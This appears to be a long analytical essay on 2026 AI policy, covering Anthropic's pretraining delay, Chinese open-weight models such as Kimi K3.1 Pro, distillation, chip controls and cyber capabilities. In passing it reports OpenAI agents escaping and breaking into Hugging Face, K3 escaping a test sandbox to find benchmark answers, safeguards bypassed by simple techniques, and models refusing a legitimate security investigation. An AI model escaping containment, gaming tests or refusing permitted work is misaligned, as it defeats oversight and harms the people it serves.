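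On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced a larger step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

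Anthropic announced two other measures along with the delay. It will not put new frontier models on general release until its misuse filters are better, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. Only the first measure restricts customers. Models already on sale remain available, including Fable 5.2, which came out three weeks before the announcement.

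Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because a six-week delay could make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, while the arrival of dangerous capabilities also depends on those competitors and on Anthropic's own smaller-scale research, which is continuing.

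It is also hard to know how much work Anthropic is giving up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pre-training some models and would now spend the time on post-training anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule that out. The transfer of more than 100 people is some evidence against it, since that would be a disruptive way to disguise a normal schedule. But Anthropic can still improve its models through post-training during the delay, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

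### What was in force when K3.1 Pro appeared

The table shows each limit's status on 23 October, when Moonshot launched the model.

| Limit | Imposed by | What it limits | Dates | Status on 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos for approved partners | Anthropic | Outside use | No end date | In force |
| Refusals and misuse filters | Developers | Outside use | No end date | In force |
| Blocks on users in China | OpenAI, Anthropic | Outside use | No end date | In force |
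| Export-control order | Commerce Department | Outside use | 12 June to 1 July | Over |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Outside use | From 26 June, probably for three weeks at most | Over |
| Early government access | US government, officially voluntary | Timing of releases | Framework reportedly final since August | Apparently in force |
| Pause in some reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Own research | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Over |
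| Pause in training and evaluation | OpenAI | Own research | 20 September to 1 October | Over |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | OpenAI | Outside use | From late September | In force |
| Delay to pre-training | Anthropic | Own research | November to January or later | Not yet begun |
| Hold on general releases | Anthropic | Outside use | Announced 30 November | Not yet begun |

None of the major pauses was in force that day. OpenAI's two pauses lasted a total of about 25 of the 99 days between the launches of K3 and K3.1 Pro, though the first affected only part of its training. The June order had ended more than two weeks before K3 came out. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were on general sale.

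The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra probably had the most direct effect on the comparison. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had a stronger model on sale in October, and K3.1 Pro would have been compared with that model instead of GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar reports that OpenAI expected a major improvement, especially on work without human help, which Moonshot had also trained for. Holding the model back therefore probably made the published gap look smaller, without changing the quality of K3.1 Pro or of OpenAI's research.

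### Misuse, security and China

The companies and the government mainly wanted these limits to keep hackers from misusing the models, or to keep the models themselves from escaping and deceiving people. Most of the limits had little to do with competition from China. The regional blocks are the clearest exception, and Anthropic's work on the security of its weights is a partial one, since a foreign competitor might try to steal them.

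In their own statements, the companies more often cite China as a reason not to slow down too much. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer to people who fear that even a slower pace would help China is that the United States can restrain Chinese developers in other ways, such as export controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Stratfor was less confident, warning in June that the government's limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

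In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) of OpenAI wrote on 9 September that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach the current frontier. He cited his colleague Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the owners of important systems can use frontier AI to fix them before attackers have anything as good.

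By that reasoning, an early release to approved partners can succeed even if the gap later closes, as long as the repairs are finished first. K3.1 Pro's overall lag of 64 days would leave very little time for them. The lag in hacking ability is probably longer, and Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months.

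## Whether restricting access slows Chinese developers

In 2026, American companies kept the weights of their strongest models private and limited who could use some of them, but Chinese open-weight models still came close to the frontier. Many people concluded that restricting access does little to slow Chinese developers. Most were writing about Kimi K3 in July or August, but K3.1 Pro seemed to strengthen their case in October. Whether they are right depends on how Chinese labs catch up and how much those labs need American models to do so.

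### The argument

On 20 July, four days after K3's launch, *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* (Werdmuller, 2026) called America's closed strategy "doomed to failure". *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that K3 had arrived a month after the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn. In September, *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) said that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for at least another six months.

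Their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. American companies and the US government restricted access to the strongest American models.
2. The gap between those models and the best Chinese open-weight models narrowed anyway.
3. If the restrictions had slowed Chinese developers, the gap would not have narrowed.
4. So the restrictions did not slow Chinese developers.

Americans did restrict access, but "restricting access" can mean very different things. Werdmuller means that American models are closed, though people can still pay to use them. Narrower restrictions, such as approved-partner programmes and the June export order, affected few of the models that people compare with Kimi. When K3.1 Pro came out, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were on general sale except in countries their developers don't serve.

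The gap narrowed from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, measured on the day each model's weights came out, though Epoch AI's averages showed it widening slightly up to May.

A narrowing gap doesn't show that a restriction has failed. The restriction could be slowing Chinese developers while something else, such as better training methods, speeds them up by more.

Many people in this debate have a stake in the answer. TechCrunch's *Making sense of the panic over Chinese AI* (2026), which is about K3, cited reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators about open Chinese models. On the other side, Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought many people badly wanted another DeepSeek moment, some because they favour open models and others because they want OpenAI and Anthropic to fail.

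### A lab's own reinforcement learning

K3.1 Pro is the best evidence of how far a Chinese lab can get with its own training, because it has the same base model as K3. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, up from 44 for K3, which reduced the gap with Opus 5.5 from 14 points to 3. Moonshot AI attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning with much more computing power.

Restricting access to American models can't block most of this training. When an automatic test can score a model's attempts at a task, such as repairing a program, Moonshot needs tasks, sandboxes and chips, but no American model. Artificial Analysis measured the biggest gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses such tests, so the results fit Moonshot's account.

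But Moonshot says it trained the model in hundreds of fields, and in many of them no simple program can judge the work. A person or a model has to decide whether a financial report is good, for example. If a lab used a closed American model to write such tasks or grade the attempts, its reinforcement learning would depend partly on access to that model. The lab could instead use its own model as the grader, since judging work is often easier than doing it. Losing access would probably make this training somewhat worse without stopping it.

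The evidence about how Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro comes mainly from Moonshot. Maier advised reading the announcement, which is mostly about benchmark gains, as a launch post rather than a technical report. Artificial Analysis measured the improvement, so it is well established. But the claim that reinforcement learning produced nearly all of it is based on Moonshot's word and on how little time there was to do anything else.

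### Published research

Chinese labs can read the same papers as everyone else. Nathan Lambert, in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, traces one idea from a university-style research paper to a frontier model. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, which built on an earlier design called Mamba. Moonshot then published its own variant, Kimi Delta Attention, and used it in K3.

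Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows as the text gets longer. The newer design keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token, partly overwriting what is out of date. It is less exact, because a fixed memory can't hold everything, but it needs much less computation on long texts. Developers usually combine the two kinds of layer.

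Moonshot says that changes like this, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. If that is right, K3 needed 40 per cent of the computing that K2's methods would have required to reach the same performance. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from published work and how much from Moonshot's own.

Limiting who may use Claude or GPT doesn't stop Chinese developers from learning from published American research. Only publishing less would do that, and it would also hurt the American groups that rely on the same papers. Lambert notes that the American research institute Ai2 used a similar design in its Olmo Hybrid model, and that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models also mix different kinds of layer.

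Published research better explains why a lab with far less money can stay close than why the gap narrowed, which it can't explain by itself because American labs can read the papers too. Lambert adds that catching up is cheaper than leading. In his view, American labs put a lot of effort into finding the next big step, while Chinese labs concentrate on repeating steps that have already worked. A follower runs fewer failed experiments, and it can learn that something is possible from a benchmark score or a customer's blog post even if its account is blocked.

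### Distillation

Distillation is the route that access restrictions could most plausibly block, because the lab needs the American model's answers.

A developer that owns the teacher can see the probability it gives to every possible next token. It trains the student to match the whole set by minimising

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the token y that the teacher chose, and can only minimise −log q(y). Averaged over many answers, the two amount to roughly the same thing, so a customer can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text. A restriction on access makes that text slower and more expensive to collect. The developer can also make it less useful, for example by hiding the model's written reasoning.

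Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of using its models' answers to train their own on an industrial scale, through millions of exchanges, Axios reported in July. Anthropic is well placed to know about the traffic because it can examine its own records, but those records don't show what a customer did with the answers or how much they improved its model. If the accusation is correct, Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers failed to prevent large-scale use.

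Lambert wrote in July that if distillation contributed to K3, it was "at most to a relatively small degree". He argued that Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that observers who attributed Chinese progress to theft were wrong. Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena similarly told The Information that Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". K3 had just beaten the leading American models on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, which a mere copy would be unlikely to do.

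Both men were judging mainly from K3's quality, which is weaker evidence than it seems because a student model can outperform its teacher, as Lambert says in the same essay. A lab can also use several teachers and take the best answers from each. Lambert has visited Moonshot and met some of the K3 team, so he knows more about how they work than most outsiders, but he also liked them a great deal. He doesn't claim to have seen the training data.

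The timing is a stronger reason to think K3 owed little to Anthropic's best model. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch, and K3's main training must have been finished before most of those days. The timing doesn't rule out a larger contribution from older Claude and GPT models, which had been available for much longer.

In Ji and Pedone's article, the researcher Florian Brand also considers worries about distillation largely overblown. He says it affects only a small part of training, and that American labs train on the outputs of other companies' models too. A rough calculation supports him on the quantity of data. Five million exchanges of 4,000 tokens each would give 20 billion tokens, or about 0.13 per cent of the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to pre-train K2.

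But a small amount of data can matter a lot if it comes at the right time. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when every attempt fails. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 6 per cent. If a few thousand good examples from a stronger model raise p to 5 per cent, that chance rises to 96 per cent, and the training procedure nearly always has a successful attempt to learn from. These success rates are only illustrative, but they show why the examples' share of tokens is a poor guide to their contribution, and why Anthropic's large number and Lambert's small one don't contradict each other.

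Moonshot credits reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro's improvement, and the scores are compatible with that. K3 already passed 13 per cent of attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on without outside help. K3.1 Pro then did better than Opus 5.5 on several coding tests, which would be hard to achieve by copying Opus alone. But Moonshot also had far more opportunity to distil this time, because Fable 5 was on sale throughout the 99 days between the two launches, and Fable 5.1 for the last 52. K3.1 Pro stayed far behind in science, but this doesn't help much to settle the question, because a lab collecting answers from Claude would probably have concentrated on coding too.

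To be effective, a ban has to stop many companies. Gul describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese labs. If just one of them distils a closed American model into its own and publishes the weights, the others can learn from the published model without using an American service.

### Chips

Chip controls limit how much computing a lab can do, so they affect all its training, including the reinforcement learning that improved K3.1 Pro. They are a different policy from restrictions on models, so citing Kimi as proof that "restrictions" failed is ambiguous without specifying which kind.

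Chinese labs seem to be short of chips. Lambert writes that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand high-end chips. Yet he has also heard that Chinese labs have meaningful amounts of computing power for training because they get around the export controls. Axios mentions extensive smuggling networks, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has said that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

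Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, claimed in July that Moonshot had broken the export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3. Neither company had publicly addressed the claim by the end of that month, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). If Kratsios is right, the controls failed to stop Moonshot, but one of China's best labs still relied on American chips, which is a reason to think better enforcement could slow it down.

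Some Chinese companies can manage without Nvidia's chips. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei's, Fortune reported. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, so DeepSeek's example is weaker evidence that China can replace Nvidia.

Access to chips is not enough to produce the best models. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can pay for and also designs its own, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind closed models when it came out, nearly three times as far as K3.1 Pro. In July, Lambert ranked Meta sixth and Google DeepMind seventh in his list of the labs with the best models, both below Moonshot, although they belong to two of the richest companies in the world.

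Three months later, however, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the new version of the Intelligence Index, and a Meta model had probably been ahead of K3.1 Pro even on the old version. Money and chips may take time to improve a model's quality, and the July comparison came at a weak point for both companies.

Lambert suggests that having few customers partly offset Chinese labs' chip shortage, because chips not needed to serve users could train the next model. That advantage is shrinking for Moonshot, which had to turn away new subscribers days after launching K3. Its revenue has grown several times over since June, which gives it more money for chips, if it can get them, but it also needs more chips to serve its additional customers.

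The shortage may also be one reason the weights are public, as Dean Ball suggested in July. In Krywko's article, an analyst named Chan says chip controls make open release more attractive to Chinese labs. The German broadcaster DW also connects the controls with China's turn to open models built on "good enough" technology. So the controls could widen the gap between American and Chinese models while narrowing the one between closed and open models, by encouraging Chinese labs to give away work they might otherwise have kept.

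### What would have happened without the restrictions

Defenders of the restrictions can argue that the gap would have been even smaller without them. Nobody can observe that directly, but analysts can examine how much each restriction could have slowed Chinese developers.

The June export order can't have slowed Chinese developers much. It took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, which would have left anyone distilling the model for K3 with 18 days of access instead of 37. K3.1 Pro came close to models that most of the world could pay to use, so its success is weak evidence of what happens when a developer withholds a model entirely.

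Mythos is the better test because Anthropic has never sold it to the general public. If access matters, Chinese models should be further behind in the abilities that Anthropic gives only to approved partners. The evidence partly fits this. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, which is longer than most estimates of the general lag. Hacking is the main ability that Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep from ordinary customers, and their filters block many of the answers a distiller would want.

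But Moonshot may have wanted its model to be bad at hacking. Constantin reports that the company deliberately cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. To separate that choice from the effect of restricted access, one would have to look at Chinese labs that made no such effort.

It is also unfair to judge most of these restrictions by whether they slowed China, because all except Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies were mainly meant to prevent misuse and give software owners time for repairs. Lambert is sceptical of many of the claimed risks and strongly favours open models, but he still thinks it safest for the best models to be available in a controlled, closed form several months before comparable open ones. A lag of a few months is useful for preventing misuse and making repairs, even if nothing can lengthen it.

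A different defence is that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation have only now begun to hold Chinese labs back, and that their lag is growing again. The best closed model was 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index in early December, and version 5 of the Intelligence Index shows large gaps in science.

Restricting access may be slowing Chinese developers, but the wider gap in November is poor evidence for it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot published its weights, and the gap always grows between Chinese releases. American labs also have more chips and may have sped up. Chip controls should affect training over many months, and the first real sign would be a late or disappointing new base model, which Moonshot hasn't needed since K3.

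### Customers who go elsewhere

Restrictions might also cost American companies business by sending customers to Chinese developers such as Moonshot. This could happen whether or not the restrictions slowed those developers' research.

The clearest case involves Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's escaped agents broke into in July. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that the company's security team first tried to investigate the attack with the most advanced American models, which refused. Models trained not to help with break-ins can also refuse to help investigate them. The team then installed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and used it to search Hugging Face's servers.

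Price can't explain this choice, which makes it better evidence than most. But it is still one investigation, in a line of work that the American filters affect unusually often. The problem was a refusal, not a ban, so Anthropic or OpenAI could fix it by giving security teams a version with fewer filters, and both already have arrangements for approved partners.

Chinese companies saw an opportunity in the June order. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 a few days later, writing that advanced AI should not "be subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules", as Fortune reported. That is a good sales pitch to a company in Berlin or Singapore that had just learned the US government could take away a product it depended on, but it doesn't show how many customers Z.ai won.

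Price seems to matter more to most customers than restrictions on access. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 came out. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) attributes the growing popularity of Chinese models in the United States to affordability and efficiency. Fortune describes American start-ups and large companies quietly adopting them to control their AI budgets. Customers would have the same reasons to switch even if every American model were on sale to everyone.

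Werdmuller argues that customers can easily leave an AI model, because a programmer can swap one for another and keep the same prompts. Customers driven away by a restriction can therefore easily come back. A company that switched to GLM-5.2 in mid-June could return to Fable 5 on 1 July. Werdmuller thinks the lasting advantage comes from the contracts and business services around a model, and the June order damaged those only if customers stopped trusting that the service would continue.

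Thompson (2026) wrote in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* on 20 July that the frontier labs would be fine, and that the United States needed open models of its own. Such models seem to solve most of the problem of lost customers, because a company that wants control over its model doesn't have to choose a Chinese one if an American one is good enough. They wouldn't help Anthropic or OpenAI, however, which lose the customer whether it moves to Amazon's Ergo or to Kimi.

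Lost customers could eventually affect the research gap too. Moonshot can spend its foreign revenue on chips and staff, while American labs would have less to invest. Lambert says Chinese labs originally published their weights to get users, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco area. If restrictions send them users, they get all three sooner. The sums are small so far. Moonshot expects about $2 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, and only part of that can be due to restrictions.

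### How to tell the explanations apart

Several observations would help, and some of them don't require anyone to see Moonshot's training data.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Another group trains K3's published weights without using closed models and gets close to K3.1 Pro's scores | Reinforcement learning was enough |
| K3.1 Pro shares rare mistakes with one American model much more often than with others | Moonshot distilled that model |
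| Chinese labs match abilities that were never on public sale as quickly as those that were | Access makes little difference |
| Chinese labs keep up with post-training updates but fall behind on new base models | Chips are the main limit |
| Foreign customers left American services after 12 June and stayed away, while American customers did not | The order cost American companies business |

The first experiment would be the most convincing, and K3's weights have been available for it since July, but it would be very expensive. Failure wouldn't prove much, because the group running it might just be worse at reinforcement learning than Moonshot.

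Looking for mistakes that two models share takes far fewer resources. The best questions have many possible wrong answers, since two models are unlikely to pick the same one by chance. However, the internet is now full of text that American models wrote, and a lab's model can pick up their habits from ordinary web pages without the lab opening an account. Investigators would therefore need to compare K3.1 Pro with K3 and look for shared mistakes that appeared only in the newer model.

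Anthropic stopped putting new frontier models on general release on 30 November, which may provide the most useful test of whether restricting access works. Chinese labs can't easily distil a model that nobody can buy. If they take much longer to match the next one than they took to match Fable 5.1, the restriction probably slowed them.

The usual time lag would be misleading here because it counts from a closed model's release date, and a model that Anthropic withholds has none. An outside evaluator such as METR would have to test the unreleased model and publish the score with the date. Otherwise, withholding the model could make open-weight models appear to catch up while they were falling further behind.

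## Hacking ability in a model anyone can download

American developers limit hacking with their models mainly by controlling access, for example with misuse filters and early releases to approved partners. These controls can't cover downloaded copies of a model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK AI Security Institute.

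The remaining option is to publish a model that is worse at hacking. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by leaving data out of its training.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning) and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

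It then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model gets the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. The released model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the removal. On the same test, K3 solved 33.3 per cent and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 85.7 per cent, according to Constantin.

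The smallest test that could produce all four scores has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 17, 19, 7 and 18. If the test was that size, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, removing the data reduced the model's 57-point gain over K3 by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

A small effect is roughly what one would expect. A model trained without security material gets no direct practice at recognising dangerous flaws or exploiting them. But much of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code or working out why a program crashed, and Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro heavily on that. The model also started from K3's weights, and leaving data out of later training doesn't erase what a model has already learned.

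Other people can also restore what Moonshot left out by training the published weights further on security data. Much of this data is public because software developers describe the flaws they have fixed. This takes more work than reversing refusals, because the model has to learn a missing skill rather than reveal one that refusal training hid. However, K3.1 Pro already programs well, so it has little to regain. The model's size is probably a bigger obstacle, because few criminals could afford the chips to retrain it, though a government could. An agent with web access could also look up some of the missing knowledge without any retraining.

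Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a weak rule, because those closed models have filters and a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro doesn't. It also sets no upper limit, so whenever closed models get better at hacking, it allows Moonshot to publish a more dangerous model.

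Moonshot may also have had a legal reason for caution. About a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The proposal came too late to be the only reason for the data removal, which Moonshot must have decided on before or during training.

### Whether independent tests contradict Moonshot

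The table shows the hacking scores for K3 and K3.1 Pro. Franzen reports the two results from Artificial Analysis. The last two rows come from a government evaluation of K3 in July.

| Test | Tester | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house exploit test | Moonshot | 33.3% | 81.0% | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 85.7% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Artificial Analysis | 58% | 95% | – |
| Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis | 41% | 64% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, 57% |
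| ExploitBench | UK and US governments | 32% | – | Leading US models, 76% on average |
| The Last Ones (steps completed out of 32) | UK and US governments | 17 | – | Leading US models, 28.5 on average |

CyberGym, the academic benchmark behind the first Artificial Analysis test, uses known flaws in real open source software. An agent succeeds by showing that it can trigger the flaw. "E2E" stands for end to end, so the agent presumably does more of the work itself in this version. The Cyber Index appears to be a broader composite of security tests, and it seems harder, since scores on it are lower.

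These results don't contradict Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro was worse at hacking than it would have been with the data. Moonshot's own test also shows a large improvement over K3. Artificial Analysis compared K3.1 Pro with K3, not with the version that had the extra training, which only Moonshot has. But it would be wrong to conclude from headlines about "curbs" that K3.1 Pro was less dangerous than K3.

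K3.1 Pro scored 5 points lower than DeepSeek's V4.1 on Moonshot's hacking test and 7 points higher on the Cyber Index, though the two testers may have used different builds of V4.1. The comparison matters because Moonshot's decision added less risk if an equally capable model was already available to download.

A score of 95 per cent on known flaws also doesn't mean the model would find 95 per cent of unknown ones. Fixes for known flaws are usually public, so a model may have seen them in training or be able to look them up. Constantin notes that in August K3 escaped a test sandbox and searched for a benchmark's answers online. There is no sign that K3.1 Pro did this in Artificial Analysis's tests.

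### Finding flaws and carrying out attacks

Attacking a company takes more than one flaw and one exploit. The attacker has to get into the network, move between machines and avoid detection, often over many hours. The published scores for K3.1 Pro mostly measure the earlier stages of an attack.

Government testers at the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed both parts for K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July. One of their two tests, ExploitBench, has 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32 per cent, all of it from partial credit. It never ran code of its own choosing, which the leading US models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The US models' average score was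 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Scores depend heavily on the target. K3 took control of the program in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of the 41 on ExploitBench. K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's test and would probably score much lower on ExploitBench too.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

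Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on limited technical tasks and was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve one of its multi-stage attack scenarios, but it had no confirmed successes when looking for flaws in real targets. Irregular thought K3 trailed the best closed models more in working reliably for long periods and recovering from setbacks than in security knowledge.

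If that is right, the hacking knowledge that Moonshot limited by removing security data matters less than persistence and recovery from errors. Long agent tasks teach both of those skills, and Moonshot put much of K3.1 Pro's extra training into them. The new model could have improved more at whole attacks than its exploit scores indicate. Repeating The Last Ones would be a good way to check, but neither government institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro by early December.

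### How far behind China is

In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios contrasted this with K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks ten weeks later. But those were general benchmarks, and K3 was well behind in hacking in the government test a week after its launch.

Other estimates mostly fall at or below the low end of Amodei's range. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a Claude model from February on short tasks and one from November on simulated networks. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months.

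Anthropic provided evidence of a shorter lag. In April it had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with similar skills had arrived. In Anthropic's tests, reported by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had released its model in August, about four months after Anthropic's announcement. The true lag is somewhat longer, because Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview before announcing it, and building exploits is only one part of an attack.

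Amodei's upper figure of twelve months therefore looks too high for exploit building, while six months is still plausible for hacking as a whole. K3.1 Pro doesn't settle the question, because Moonshot says only that it trails closed models by at least three months, and nobody has published an independent comparison with older closed models.

The best closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration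 mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

GPT-6 Astra went on public sale in September. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind closed ones, one could match it at this kind of attack between January and April 2027. That is an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that the earlier lag might not hold after the large jumps closed models made in the spring.

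All these estimates compare what models can do with their safeguards off, but ordinary customers can't turn off the filters on American models. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never worked against the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, and people have found ways around its filters before. Still, an attacker could plausibly get more help from an open-weight model that is six months behind than from a newer closed model that refuses.

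### The safety case for publishing the weights

Moonshot argues that open weights help defenders because more organisations can check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The investigation at Hugging Face, where American models refused to help and GLM-5.2 did the work, is an example. Anthropic also accepts that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

Approved-partner programmes also help defenders, by giving them tools before attackers have them. Fasano and colleagues say that participants in Anthropic's programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains an old program is unlikely to be invited, and could use K3.1 Pro through a hosting company for a modest fee.

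A software flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day, but only defenders have to wait for users to install fixes. Removing security data from training doesn't solve this, because it makes the model worse at the inspections that Moonshot says defenders need.

There is also a political argument for open weights. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who thinks the clearest reason to publish models is to prevent a concentration of power. If only a few American companies have the best hacking tools, everyone else has to trust those companies and the government that regulates them. K3.1 Pro reduces that dependence for anyone with enough hardware to run it.

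Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

Publishing K3.1 Pro probably added only moderate risk, because GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's model were already available. The bigger danger is that Moonshot will apply the same rule to a later model that can break into well-defended networks. Closed models may be even better by then, in which case the release would meet Moonshot's standard.

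## What Washington said and what it can do

American officials seem to have said almost nothing in public about K3.1 Pro by name. News coverage from 23 October to early December contains no obvious statement on it from the White House, a federal agency or a member of Congress, although a remark in a hearing or on social media could easily have gone unreported. In July, by contrast, Trump's current and former advisers argued publicly about K3 within days.

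Timing probably explains part of the silence. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro eleven days before the midterm elections and published the weights the day after them. Trump left for Asia on 16 November to meet Xi Jinping, during a trade truce that Tang (2026) called fragile in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The White House therefore had a reason to avoid a dispute over one Chinese company.

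Washington did act on Chinese AI in general during those weeks. The Commerce Department issued a rule on renting American chips abroad on 16 November. Two days later, Reuters reported that the administration might make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and on 20 November two House committee chairmen published a report on the same subject. K3.1 Pro doesn't appear to have caused any of this. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the chip rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. The House investigation began in April, before K3 came out.

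### The response to K3 in July

Even before K3, on 8 July, *CNBC* relayed a report that the US government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese models (Cooper, 2026).

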